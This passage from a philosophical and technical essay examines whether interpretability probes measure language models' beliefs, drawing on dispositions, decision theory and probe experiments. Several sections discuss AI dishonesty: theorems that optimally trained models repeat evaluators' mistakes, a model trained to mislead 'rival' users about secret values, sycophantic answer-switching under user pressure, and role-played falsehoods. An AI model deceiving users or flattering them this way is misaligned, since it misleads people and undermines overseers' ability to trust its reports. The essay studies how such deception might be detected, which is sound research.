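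A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the model can learn to predict those mistakes, the best way to earn reward is to repeat them, so every model that performs optimally will be dishonest.

The proofs assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the model is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that the model is asked only for the values of variables. The theorem about mistakes also assumes that the model's answers affect only its reward, and it holds for almost all environments where that is true.

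The first result shows that training with perfect feedback isn't guaranteed to produce an honest model. It may still produce one, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. The theorem also doesn't apply to training that favours honest models for some reason other than their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which could include probes, to provide feedback.

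The theorems concern the training of models, but correct labels leave the same ambiguity in a supervised probe. When choosing a probe, however, researchers can consider its accuracy and also investigate how the model uses the direction the probe reads.

### Faulty methods or a deeper problem

A defender of probes can reply that most of these failures belong to particular methods. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and judges that later work with linear probes gave compelling evidence that models represent truth. In the toy model, too, a probe trained on enough negated statements would learn to use the right number. The sceptic can answer that varied training doesn't always solve the problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied several kinds of probe to altered versions of statements and concluded that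 models' representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. (Experiments in 2026 found further confounds.)

Levinstein and Herrmann are sceptical of the probes they tested, but they don't rule out that language models have beliefs. Some critics argue that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies, and that tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. Whether it does is an empirical question.

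To answer the sceptic, researchers would first need test cases in which the properties a probe might be tracking differ. A good probe should give the same verdict on a claim whether or not someone such as Alice agrees with it, whether or not a popular misconception contradicts it, and whether the test sentence states the claim or negates it. But if the model itself accepts the misconception, a probe of its beliefs should label the misconception true, and researchers could use the model's choices to check independently whether it does accept it.

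Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest a test for degrees of belief. Researchers would tell the model that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones, and that someone draws a ball at random. The right label for "The ball drawn is purple" is 0.4, so a probe could learn from many such cases without treating every statement as true or false. As with the hidden Markov models, researchers would still need to check that the model assigns the same probabilities, for instance by looking at the risks it takes.

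Finally, what the probe reads has to function in the model as a belief, and not as one of the desires that Keeling and Street mention. Steering can provide evidence of this if it changes the model's answers, inferences and choices together.

No set of tests could rule out every property that agrees with truth in all the cases tried. The same is true of people, since everything a friend says and does is compatible with some bizarre belief that nobody has thought to check. We ignore most of these possibilities because we have no reason to expect them. But we do have reason to expect a language model to represent common opinion or the views of a particular character, because both help it predict what people write, so tests of probes should concentrate on ruling out those two alternatives.

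## Unexpressed dispositions and the comparison with money balances

Suppose a company trains the lorry-routing model to refuse every bet. The model may still be more confident in one bridge holding than in another, and a probe might detect the difference. On the betting interpretation, though, a credence is a disposition to bet, and this model never bets. Anyone who says it has credences must explain how a disposition can exist, and have a definite strength, when no choice expresses it.

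### A packed glass and a sorcerer's glass

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object need not do anything in particular to have a disposition. On the simplest account, which Ryle accepted, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

That account fails for a glass wrapped in thick padding. The glass wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it still seems fragile. Philosophers say that the padding masks the disposition.

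Testing a finkish disposition, such as that of the wire with a circuit-breaker, removes the disposition itself. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass. If anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it before it can break, so the glass would survive a blow. But he has done nothing to it yet, and it is physically identical to the other glasses from the same production line. Those glasses are fragile, so Lewis concludes that this one is too.

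Behaviour can also suggest a disposition that isn't there. A polystyrene dish isn't fragile, but it will break after a blow if someone who hates the sound it makes when struck tears it apart. Similarly, a model with a fixed rule against using bridges at night will avoid a bridge then even if it is confident that the bridge will hold.

Lewis's solution is to define dispositions by their causal basis. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some internal property B such that, if someone struck it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together make it break. The sorcerer's glass passes this test because it would break if it kept B. The packed glass fails because it would keep B and still survive. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that the account handles finks but not masks, and proposes a further repair.

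Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple account. They say that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Both sides agree about what would happen if someone unpacked the glass, but the dispute matters for probes because Lewis's argument assumes that physically identical things have the same dispositions. If Choi and Gundersen are right, a model's dispositions depend partly on its surroundings, such as software that deletes any bet the model tries to place, and a probe that reads only activations can't detect those surroundings.

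In the model that refuses bets, the obstacle to betting is in the weights. Choi argues that nothing can have a disposition that its own internal properties would always remove. On this view, a glass isn't fragile if the way it is made would cause a blow to toughen it. Several philosophers disagree. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* looks for features that explain why such internal interference seems possible for some dispositions and absurd for others. If Choi is right, the trained model has no disposition to bet. But it may still send heavier lorries over one bridge than over another, so it would lack credences only if credences were just dispositions to bet.

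An unexpressed disposition can also be measurable. A materials scientist could examine a packed glass under a microscope and conclude that it is fragile, because other glasses with the same structure have broken. If no glass had ever broken, she wouldn't know which structure to look for. Similarly, a probe could measure a credence that the model's choices don't express in one situation, but only if researchers have checked the probe in situations where the model's credences do affect its choices.

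Masks may also be incomplete, and *On dispositional masks* stresses that many are probabilistic. If training has made the model refuse 95% of bets, the few it accepts could still show how its willingness to bet varies with the price.

### A balance in a frozen account

A bank balance is a more familiar example of an unexpressed power. Someone with £100 in the bank has the power to buy £100 worth of goods. She has this power even while she is asleep or the shops are closed, and the bank can measure it by checking its ledger, without waiting for her to buy anything. Perhaps a credence is also a power that exists even when it isn't being used, and a researcher could read it from a model's activations without offering the model a bet.

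Suppose a court freezes two customers' accounts, one holding £100 and the other £10,000. Neither customer can spend any of the money, so their purchases won't reveal the difference, but the bank's ledger still will. The freeze is a mask because it leaves each balance in place but stops it from having its usual effect. A finkish balance would be one that the bank confiscated as soon as the customer tried to withdraw money.

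The comparison with money balances shows that it is coherent to talk about a definite amount of something that no choice expresses. Whether it also supports reading credences from activations depends on how similar the two cases are.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares credence with mass. He points out that the choice of kilograms or pounds is a convention, but mass itself isn't. A lump of iron would have the same mass even if there were no people to weigh it. Mass is a better comparison than money for anyone who thinks credences are real psychological quantities, because money depends on people's agreements. But no ledger records masses, and we know about them only from how things behave.

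### The ledger and the activation

A ledger is strong evidence of a balance because banks and courts treat it as the record of what the bank owes. The rules also cover mistakes, so if a clerk credits £100 to the wrong customer, the bank can reverse the entry, and there are procedures for deciding who owns the money.

No rule makes an activation a credence. Whether part of an activation varies with the model's confidence depends on how the network works, and researchers have to find that out. A probe's readout is less like a ledger entry than like the dealer's estimate of a lump's mass from its size, which we can trust only if somebody has checked the method against a scale.

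There may also be more than one record of beliefs. *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (Owens, 2014) quotes the philosopher Stephen Stich's suggestion that a mind might keep "two sets of books", one behind what it says and the other behind the rest of its behaviour. Something like this happens in people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. If a researcher shows such a patient a picture on the left side of the visual field, the patient can pick out a related picture with the left hand but may deny having seen anything.

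If a firm keeps two sets of books, a court can decide which is correct, but nothing comparable settles which of a mind's internal records contains its beliefs. Owens takes this as a reason not to identify beliefs with internal states at all. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models often don't have two conflicting records, since one hidden number was enough to predict both what the models reported and what they decided. But that number was inferred from the models' outputs, and two internal states that usually agree could produce the same result.

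### Pounds and readouts

A probe's readout depends on how researchers trained the probe, so a readout of 0.6 has no fixed meaning, unlike a balance of 100 pounds.

We shouldn't expect part of the activation to equal 0.6 when the credence is 0.6, because other numbers could represent the same credence. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that we could multiply all of an agent's credences by ten, so that 0.6 became 6, and predict the same preferences. Every option's expected utility would also be ten times as large, so their order wouldn't change. Less obviously, we could replace each credence p with 10^p. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two incompatible propositions would become about 3.98 and 2.51, and we would multiply them instead of adding them to get the number for "one or the other". We would also have to change the formula for an option's value to match. We could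 likewise measure lengths on a scale where we multiply two rods' numbers to get the number for the rods joined end to end.

A network could represent a credence of 0.6 with almost any number, as long as its later layers combined such numbers in the corresponding way. To convert activations into credences, researchers need either to know how the network combines those activations or to have some fixed points on the scale.

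A lottery could provide reference points for measuring a model's credence. Researchers might tell the model that one of 100 tickets will win at random, then record its activation for "One of the first 60 tickets will win". If the activation for "The bridge will carry ten tonnes" has the same component along the relevant direction, that is some evidence that the model's credence in the bridge claim is 0.6. Like the urn that Levinstein and Herrmann suggested, this method works only if the model accepts the stated chances and represents its confidence about lotteries and bridges in the same way.

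### Checking the entry

A customer who doubts the ledger can try to withdraw her £100. If a court has frozen the account, she can wait until it lifts the freeze. Lifting the freeze doesn't change the balance, and the £100 she withdraws is worth £100 whatever she plans to do with it.

To check a credence that no choice expresses, researchers have to change the incentives until some choice expresses it. The change could affect the credence itself, which is the same interference problem that bets face. Language models make part of this problem easier to handle. In models of the kind described at the start, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so text added at the end of a prompt leaves the earlier activations unchanged. A researcher can take a readout, then continue the same prompt with a different offer each time, like striking identical copies of the sorcerer's glass in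 different ways. An offer can still change what the model computes next, but the first readout records the model's state before the offer.

Changing the incentives also requires some knowledge of what the agent wants. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes an election expert who believes a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about her winnings. She therefore sees no point in betting on him, and her bets look like those of someone who is certain he will lose. A better prize might be one she would still want if he won, such as a plane ticket out of the country. But the ticket may be worth much less to her if he loses, and we would need to know how much less before we could work out her credence from her choices.

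### Two credences behind the same bets

The expert's case is extreme, but even in milder versions of it, choices don't determine credences. A balance of £100 pays for the same goods whatever the customer wants, whereas a credence affects choice only in combination with desires, and different combinations of the two can lead to exactly the same choices.

Suppose the routing model is willing to bet fuel credits on whether the bridge will carry ten tonnes, and its credence that it will is 0.6. The model values credits for the deliveries they pay for, and each credit pays for twice as many if the bridge holds, because the route is shorter. When the model evaluates a bet, it therefore gives a credit gained or lost a weight of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if the bridge holds and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 if it fails, a ratio of 3 to 1.

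A second model has a credence of 0.75 and values credits equally in both cases, so its weights are 0.75 and 0.25, also a ratio of 3 to 1. If a bet gains g credits when the bridge holds and loses l when it fails, both models will accept it whenever 3g is greater than l. If a bet gains g when the bridge fails and loses l when it holds, both will accept it whenever g is greater than 3l. The two models therefore accept exactly the same bets. Each will pay up to 0.75 credits for a bet that returns 1 credit if the bridge holds, and will sell that bet for 0.75 or more. On the betting interpretation, both models have a credence of 0.75, so the first model does not have a credence of 0.6.

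Other combinations give the same ratio, such as a credence of 0.5 with credits worth three times as much if the bridge holds, or 0.9 with credits worth a third as much. In general, if a credit is worth k times as much when the proposition is true and the credence is q, the betting price is

price = kq / (kq + 1 − q).

A balance compares the masses in its two pans only because gravity is equally strong on both sides. If gravity were twice as strong on the left, 0.6 kg there would balance 1.2 kg on the right. Similarly, a bet measures credence multiplied by value, so it measures credence alone only when the value is the same on both sides.

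Offering more kinds of bet doesn't help tell the two models apart. Suppose they choose between a prize if the bridge holds and the same prize if a spinner lands on red, which has a 0.75 chance of happening. For the first model, the bet on the bridge is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per credit, and the bet on the spinner is worth 0.75 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.2. The first model is therefore indifferent between the bets, and so is the second. New evidence doesn't separate the models either. If an engineer's report is twice as likely when the bridge is strong, both models' ratios double to 6 to 1.

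### State-dependent utility

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of money depends on which state of the world is real. Their best-known example came from letters between Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result.

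Suppose he thinks she is as likely to live as to die, but would enjoy money half as much if she died. He will bet as if his credence in her survival were 2/3. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he will bet as if he were certain she would live.

Some kinds of state-dependent utility show up in choices. Suppose her death would make Mr Smith more cautious, so that a prize of x dollars would be worth x to him if she lived and √x if she died. He can bet on her death, which he gives a credence of 0.5, or on some event that could happen only if she lived, which he gives 0.1. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. With a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. This reversal breaks one of Savage's axioms, so an observer could tell that something is wrong. In the case where he would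 enjoy all money half as much, his choices obey every axiom, and an observer couldn't tell from them that 2/3 isn't his credence.

Savage replied that the outcomes need a fuller description, such as "$50 and my wife has died" or "$50 and my wife has lived". Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require preferences about impossible options, such as one that leaves Mr Smith with $50 and a living wife even if the operation kills her.

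Edi Karni and David Schmeidler propose asking Mr Smith to compare imaginary lotteries with stated chances of outcomes such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded". Because the chances are stated, his opinion about the operation doesn't affect his answers. The theorist can use the answers to learn how much money would be worth to him in each case, and then work out his credence from his bets. But nobody can offer him a real choice between a world where his wife has lived and one where she has died, so his preferences between these lotteries are not choices. Baccelli concludes that choices alone can't identify the beliefs of someone who has no influence over the event. In *State-Dependent Strength-of-Preference*, Nakamura (2015) likewise says that preferences among acts can't yield unique probabilities in these cases "without auxiliary devices". Nakamura adds information about how strongly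 the person prefers one outcome to another once the result is known.

### What a probe could add

If a model's choices don't determine its credence and something else must, an internal measure is one candidate. It might show that the first routing model's credence is 0.6, although every bet the model accepts is consistent with 0.75. This is the best argument that a probe could provide information that choices don't, because it doesn't assume that the model is irrational or dishonest, or that researchers have collected too few choices.

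The argument works only if the two models really differ. A constructivist thinks that credences and utilities are only ways of describing preferences, so a credence of 0.6 with double value and a credence of 0.75 with equal value are two descriptions of the same thing. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies on behalf of realists, who think that credences are psychological states that help cause preferences. A change of scale, such as multiplying every credence by ten, keeps equal numbers equal. If a credit has the same value whether or not the bridge holds, no change of scale can give it two different values. So if the two descriptions describe psychologies at all, they describe different ones.

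This reply assumes realism, but we also have ordinary reasons to distinguish the models. If a new contract made credits pay for the same number of deliveries in both cases, the first model's price would fall to 0.6, while the second model's would stay at 0.75. A broad dispositionalist can add that the two would probably report different probabilities and make different plans. The example therefore counts most heavily against defining a credence by the agent's present bets, but it doesn't show that credences are more than the full set of an agent's dispositions.

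It also doesn't show that any probe measures credences, because the missing information could come from elsewhere. Mrs Smith could ask her husband what he thinks, and researchers could ask a capable model for a probability. A second measure may not need to produce probabilities, since a reliable ranking of propositions by confidence would distinguish the two routing models. The first should be less confident in the bridge than in a lottery win for someone with 70 of the 100 tickets, and the second should be more confident. In a related result, *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* proves that, under certain conditions, an agent's preferences and a separate ranking of propositions by confidence together fix a unique probability function.

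A probe can provide this information only if it measures the credence itself, not the credence multiplied by value. If researchers train it on betting prices, the label for the first model is 0.75, so the probe will learn the wrong number. Training it only on bets for which credits have the same value either way wouldn't determine whether it tracks the price or the credence, because the two are equal in those cases.

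Researchers could then change how much a credit is worth and leave the evidence about the bridge alone. If the probe reads the credence, it should go on returning 0.6 while the first model's price rises from 0.6 to 0.75. This isn't sufficient, because a probe that merely detected how favourable the engineer's report was would also give a steady readout. A stronger test would put each readout into the formula as q, with known values of k, and see how well the results predicted the model's prices for many bridges. For example, when k is 2, a readout of 0.3 should go with a price of about 0.46. (Some experiments have found that readouts and choices diverge, but a divergence alone doesn't show that the readout is the credence.)

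This test works only when researchers know what a credit is worth to the model in each case, and then they can calculate the credence from its choices without a probe. They need a probe when they don't know those values or when the model makes no relevant choices, but then they can't directly check the readout. They would have to rely on the probe's record in cases they could check, as the materials scientist does with a packed glass. This is reasonable if the model represents its confidence in the same way in both kinds of case, but a good record in one kind doesn't guarantee that it does.

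## Whether probes separate what a model holds true from what it will say

A truth probe trained only on cases in which the model was honest may be detecting what the model is about to say, because in those cases what it says always matches what it holds true. Suppose the lorry-routing model always tells its own dispatchers the truth about bridges, and its activations contain one number for whether the bridge will hold and another for what the model is about to say. A probe trained on those exchanges could be reading either number.

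The difference appears when a rival firm asks about the same bridges and the model misleads it:

| Who asks | Bridge will hold | Model will say it holds | Readout of truth | Readout of coming answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dispatcher | No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rival | Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rival | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher readout than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a reversed ranking scores 0. Both readouts score 1 on the dispatchers' questions. On the rival's questions, the first still scores 1 but the second scores 0. A researcher who mistook the second for a truth probe might conclude that the model no longer represented the truth, even though the activations still contain the first number.

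Real probes can mix the two numbers, and the mixture may depend on something as trivial as their size. Let t be 1 if the bridge will hold and −1 if it won't, and let s be 1 or −1 according to what the model will say. If the activation is (t, s), a training method that penalises large weights, as most do, gives both numbers equal weight. On the rival's questions s = −t, so the two cancel and every readout is 0.5. If the activation is (t, 2s), the same method gives weights proportional to (1, 2). The weighted sum for the rival is then proportional to t − 4t = −3t, and the ranking is exactly reversed. If the activation is (2t, s), the ranking is perfect. The training labels are equally ambiguous in all three cases. (The probes that stumbled over negation in 2023 had a similar problem with a different pair of labels.)

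### An ally and a rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, turned this situation into a game. Each prompt states a secret value, such as an access flag of 1, followed by a request for it from a user who claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite. Each prompt also sets a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

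The true value always matches the answer the task prescribes on ally trials, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and is always the opposite of that answer on rival trials. So when a probe trained only on ally trials is tested on rival trials, its AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it misled rivals on every test trial. In the final layer, probes trained only on trials with allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth across three training runs. Probes trained on trials with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. These probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. But too few examples would more likely produce a score near 0.5 than an almost perfect reversal.

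In several models, the probes trained only on allies also scored 1.000 in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones. This would make sense if the number for the coming answer grows toward the output, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

Two other models learned to give rivals the same value every time, whatever the truth was. Probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. A probe of the prescribed answer should have scored near 0, and a probe of the model's actual answer about 0.5, so these probes seem to have mostly read the truth. When training labels fit all three properties, they don't determine which one a probe reads.

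Testing a probe on additional honest cases doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a simpler version of the game, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 instructions about misleading rivals. New probes trained for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe trained under another instruction and not retrained scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one instruction, both probes were perfectly accurate on fresh ally trials, but on the same rival trials the old probe scored 0.986 and the new one scored 0.080.

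The prompt states the secret value, so a successful probe might only be reading a retained copy of that sentence. Jayabahu therefore also tried prompts that gave the lengths of two queues and a rule for working out the value from them. A probe trained on both kinds of user did no better than chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B, but reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the value, the probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model had to compute the answer. However, three attempts to train a model to mislead rivals about a value it had to work out failed, so the clearest reversal and the clearest evidence of computation come from different experiments.

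### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction (such as Frodo carrying the Ring to Mordor), and judgments about whether an action was wrong. Probes trained on any one kind had AUROCs above 0.95 on new examples of the same kind and worked well on the other four.

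The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions. They then repeated each question, introduced by a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched from its first answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie.

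In the other test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A user who gives this instruction expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the false statements honest and the true ones lies. Under these labels, a probe of literal truth should score near 0, and a probe of whether a statement meets the user's expectations should score near 1. The actual score of 0.55 is close to neither. Probes trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which suggests that they had partly learned to classify true statements as false and false ones as true.

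A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some truth directions that apply very generally and others that apply to only one or a few kinds of statement. A narrowly trained probe that fails elsewhere may therefore just have missed the general direction. But the general probe must count "Paris is the capital of France" as honest after an ordinary request and dishonest after the instruction to pretend. The model's view of Paris needn't have changed, so the probe seems to measure honesty in context rather than belief.

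Two probes can also be more alike than their directions suggest. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two probes' weights, accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes worked on one another's data. Another measure accounted for 98%:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where w_A and w_B are the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how their entries vary together. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores before the sigmoid, so it is no surprise that it predicts whether one probe can do the other's job. For example, the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions. But if the second number in the activation hardly ever varies, the two probes will agree about almost every input.

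Training a model as a chat assistant seems to make its sycophantic answers harder for probes to detect. In a separate comparison, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers from the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 on those from the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other falsehoods.

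Calling these answers lies assumes that the model still accepted its first answer. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and someone unsure about a physics question may reasonably change her mind when a professor disagrees. The model was less likely to switch when it had been more confident at first, which is consistent with weighing evidence but could also be cautious flattery. If it did sometimes change its mind, a good probe of its beliefs would count the new answer as true, and part of the failure would be due to the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn more generally, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that researchers often establish what a model believes in one context and then assume it believes the same thing in another.

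### Evidence earlier in the prompt

A model's beliefs about a sentence ought to depend on relevant information that comes before it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied whether truth directions in several older models respond to such information. One of their prompts includes the question of whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, followed by a statement that one of the answers is correct or incorrect. Some versions add premises before that statement, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere.

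For Llama 2 7B, one probe trained on prompts without premises gave an average readout of about 0.50 without premises, 0.78 after premises that supported the answer, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. A credence should change in this way. A probe can't be a good measure of what the model now believes if its readout for "The bridge will carry ten tonnes" stays the same after a driver reports that the bridge has collapsed.

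Irrelevant text also moved the readout. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of the premises with random ones, the readout shifted on average about as much as it did with the real premises. Unrelated premises had 90% of the real premises' effect. Training the probe on prompts that included premises reduced the effect to 52% for random letters and 58% for unrelated premises, which is still large for text that has no bearing on the answer. This is a fault in the probe as a measure of rational belief, although the model's own beliefs might conceivably be this erratic.

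Schouten and colleagues also changed the prompts to call the premises incorrect. A model might accept such a remark, or it might ignore the remark and use its own assessment of the premise. They scored how far each probe departed from each policy and noted that no probe could score perfectly on both. In later layers, the version of OLMo 7B trained to follow instructions leaned further towards accepting the remarks than the base version did.

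A good reasoner might give a report partial weight rather than accept it outright or ignore it. Suppose the routing model has a credence of 0.5 that a girder is sound, and thinks the bridge has a 0.95 chance of holding if the girder is sound and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. An inspector who is sometimes wrong then reports that the girder is sound, which raises the model's credence in the girder to 0.8. Its credence that the bridge will hold should become 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. If the inspector had instead reported a crack, and the credence in the girder had fallen to 0.2, the result would be 0.43. Taking the reports at face value would give 0.95 and 0.3, and ignoring them would give 0.625 both times. Intermediate readouts may therefore reflect reasonable doubts about a source.

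In a further experiment, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activation for a premise towards the false end of the truth direction. Readouts for answers the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, which suggests the direction plays some part in the model's inferences.

### Characters, likelihood and compliance

Telling a model to play a flat-earther gives it no evidence that the earth is flat. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used 15 such characters, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The 8,916 answers, from three models, pair each model's truthful answer as a helpful assistant with its false answer in character.

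The model's default belief here means the position it takes consistently as an assistant when it has no incentive to lie. A probe succeeds if it ranks answers that agree with this belief above false answers given in character. The probe could do this just by recognising the instruction to play a character, so a second test placed both kinds of answer after that instruction.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something else a probe might be reading. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more probable. The persona test introduces a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. The compliance test asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compares the answers "(13)" and "[11]", of which only the wrong one follows the instruction.

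The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight earlier probes they tested, and for a new one of their own:

| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
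| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4 on compliance, so they usually ranked wrong answers in the correct brackets above correct answers in the wrong brackets. The eighth scored 0.956, but it ranked everything backwards in the persona test. Compliance is close to what Jayabahu calls the prescribed answer. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so together they give good reason to suspect that many truth probes partly measure what the instructions call for.

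von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts, together with questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. In those questions the true answer was both disobedient and improbable, so the probe had to learn to distinguish truth from compliance and likelihood. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three special tests are therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because it had seen no such characters in training.

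There are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same instruction to play a character.

In the tests with characters, the true answer and the model's default belief were also always the same, because the study discarded every question that the assistant answered incorrectly. Separating them would require questions on which the assistant sincerely accepts something false.

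### Playing a historical figure

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses a truth probe to test whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true or only what it writes. The characters are ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general character types from particular periods.

They used four methods to make models adopt these roles. The first three were describing the figure at the start of the prompt, supplying up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life without giving a name, and training the model further on 300 answers in character. The fourth, which they call Open Character Training, started from a written account of the figure's outlook. The model learned to prefer answers that fitted this account, then trained on descriptions of itself written in character.

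For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

The main test concerned claims that are false but that the figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. The controls were false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the readouts so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the models assert the false claims, then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claims. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

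| Further training | Rise in readout | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it uses different claims, and its rise in readout is for historical falsehoods such as denials of atrocities. The first two rows suggest that a model can speak fluently as Darwin without accepting what Darwin believed. After the lighter training, models often withdrew a claim while staying in character.

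Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. After the lighter training, the false claims that the figures would have accepted had an average readout of 0.43, but the training had raised it by only 0.05. Most of the readout must therefore have been present before training, perhaps because claims that people once believed sound more plausible. The control claims don't fully rule out this explanation, because ideas that people once accepted probably also appear in print more often than ideas that nobody accepted.

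In reply, they report that a probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of false claim has a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. But Ying and colleagues found that such angles are a poor guide to whether two probes give similar readouts. The tests by von Klinski and colleagues give a better reason to discount likelihood. In the same model, a probe trained on similar plain statements scored 0.982 on likelihood, but only 0.070 on compliance. This evidence is only suggestive, because that probe may have read a different layer.

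The readouts were also weakly related to behaviour. The lightly trained model defended about 7% of claims whose readouts were one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. Even so, it is not obvious why a probe that detected only the topic or the character would predict which of the character's claims the model would defend.

### Whose belief the probe reads

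Smith and colleagues take an interpretationist view of belief, which they think is harder to apply to a chatbot than to an animal. We can usually guess that a dog wants food, and then infer what it believes from where it looks. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. And if a model that only talks contradicts itself, we have no other actions to help us tell which statement it believes.

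They describe two cases that look alike but probably differ. In the first, a prompt told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asked whether they were secure. The model wrote a scene in which the agent snaps to attention and insists that all is well. In scenarios from the same collection, Gemini models almost always returned to their real identity when a user told them to stop role-playing.

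In the second case, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini kept saying so under ordinary questioning, though strong evidence or unusually forceful prompts could change its answer. A prompt that told it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues suspect that the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If they are right, "I am Qwen" is false but sincere, and a probe that labelled it a lie would be wrong about Gemini's belief, even though the statement is false.

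On a broad dispositional view, a character's belief becomes the model's own as it shows up in more of the model's other behaviour. A flat-earther character that retracts the claim at the first challenge matches very little of the pattern for believing it. The models given Open Character Training match more of the pattern, because they defended their claims and drew conclusions from them. Some of them may be between believing and not believing, like Geraldine.

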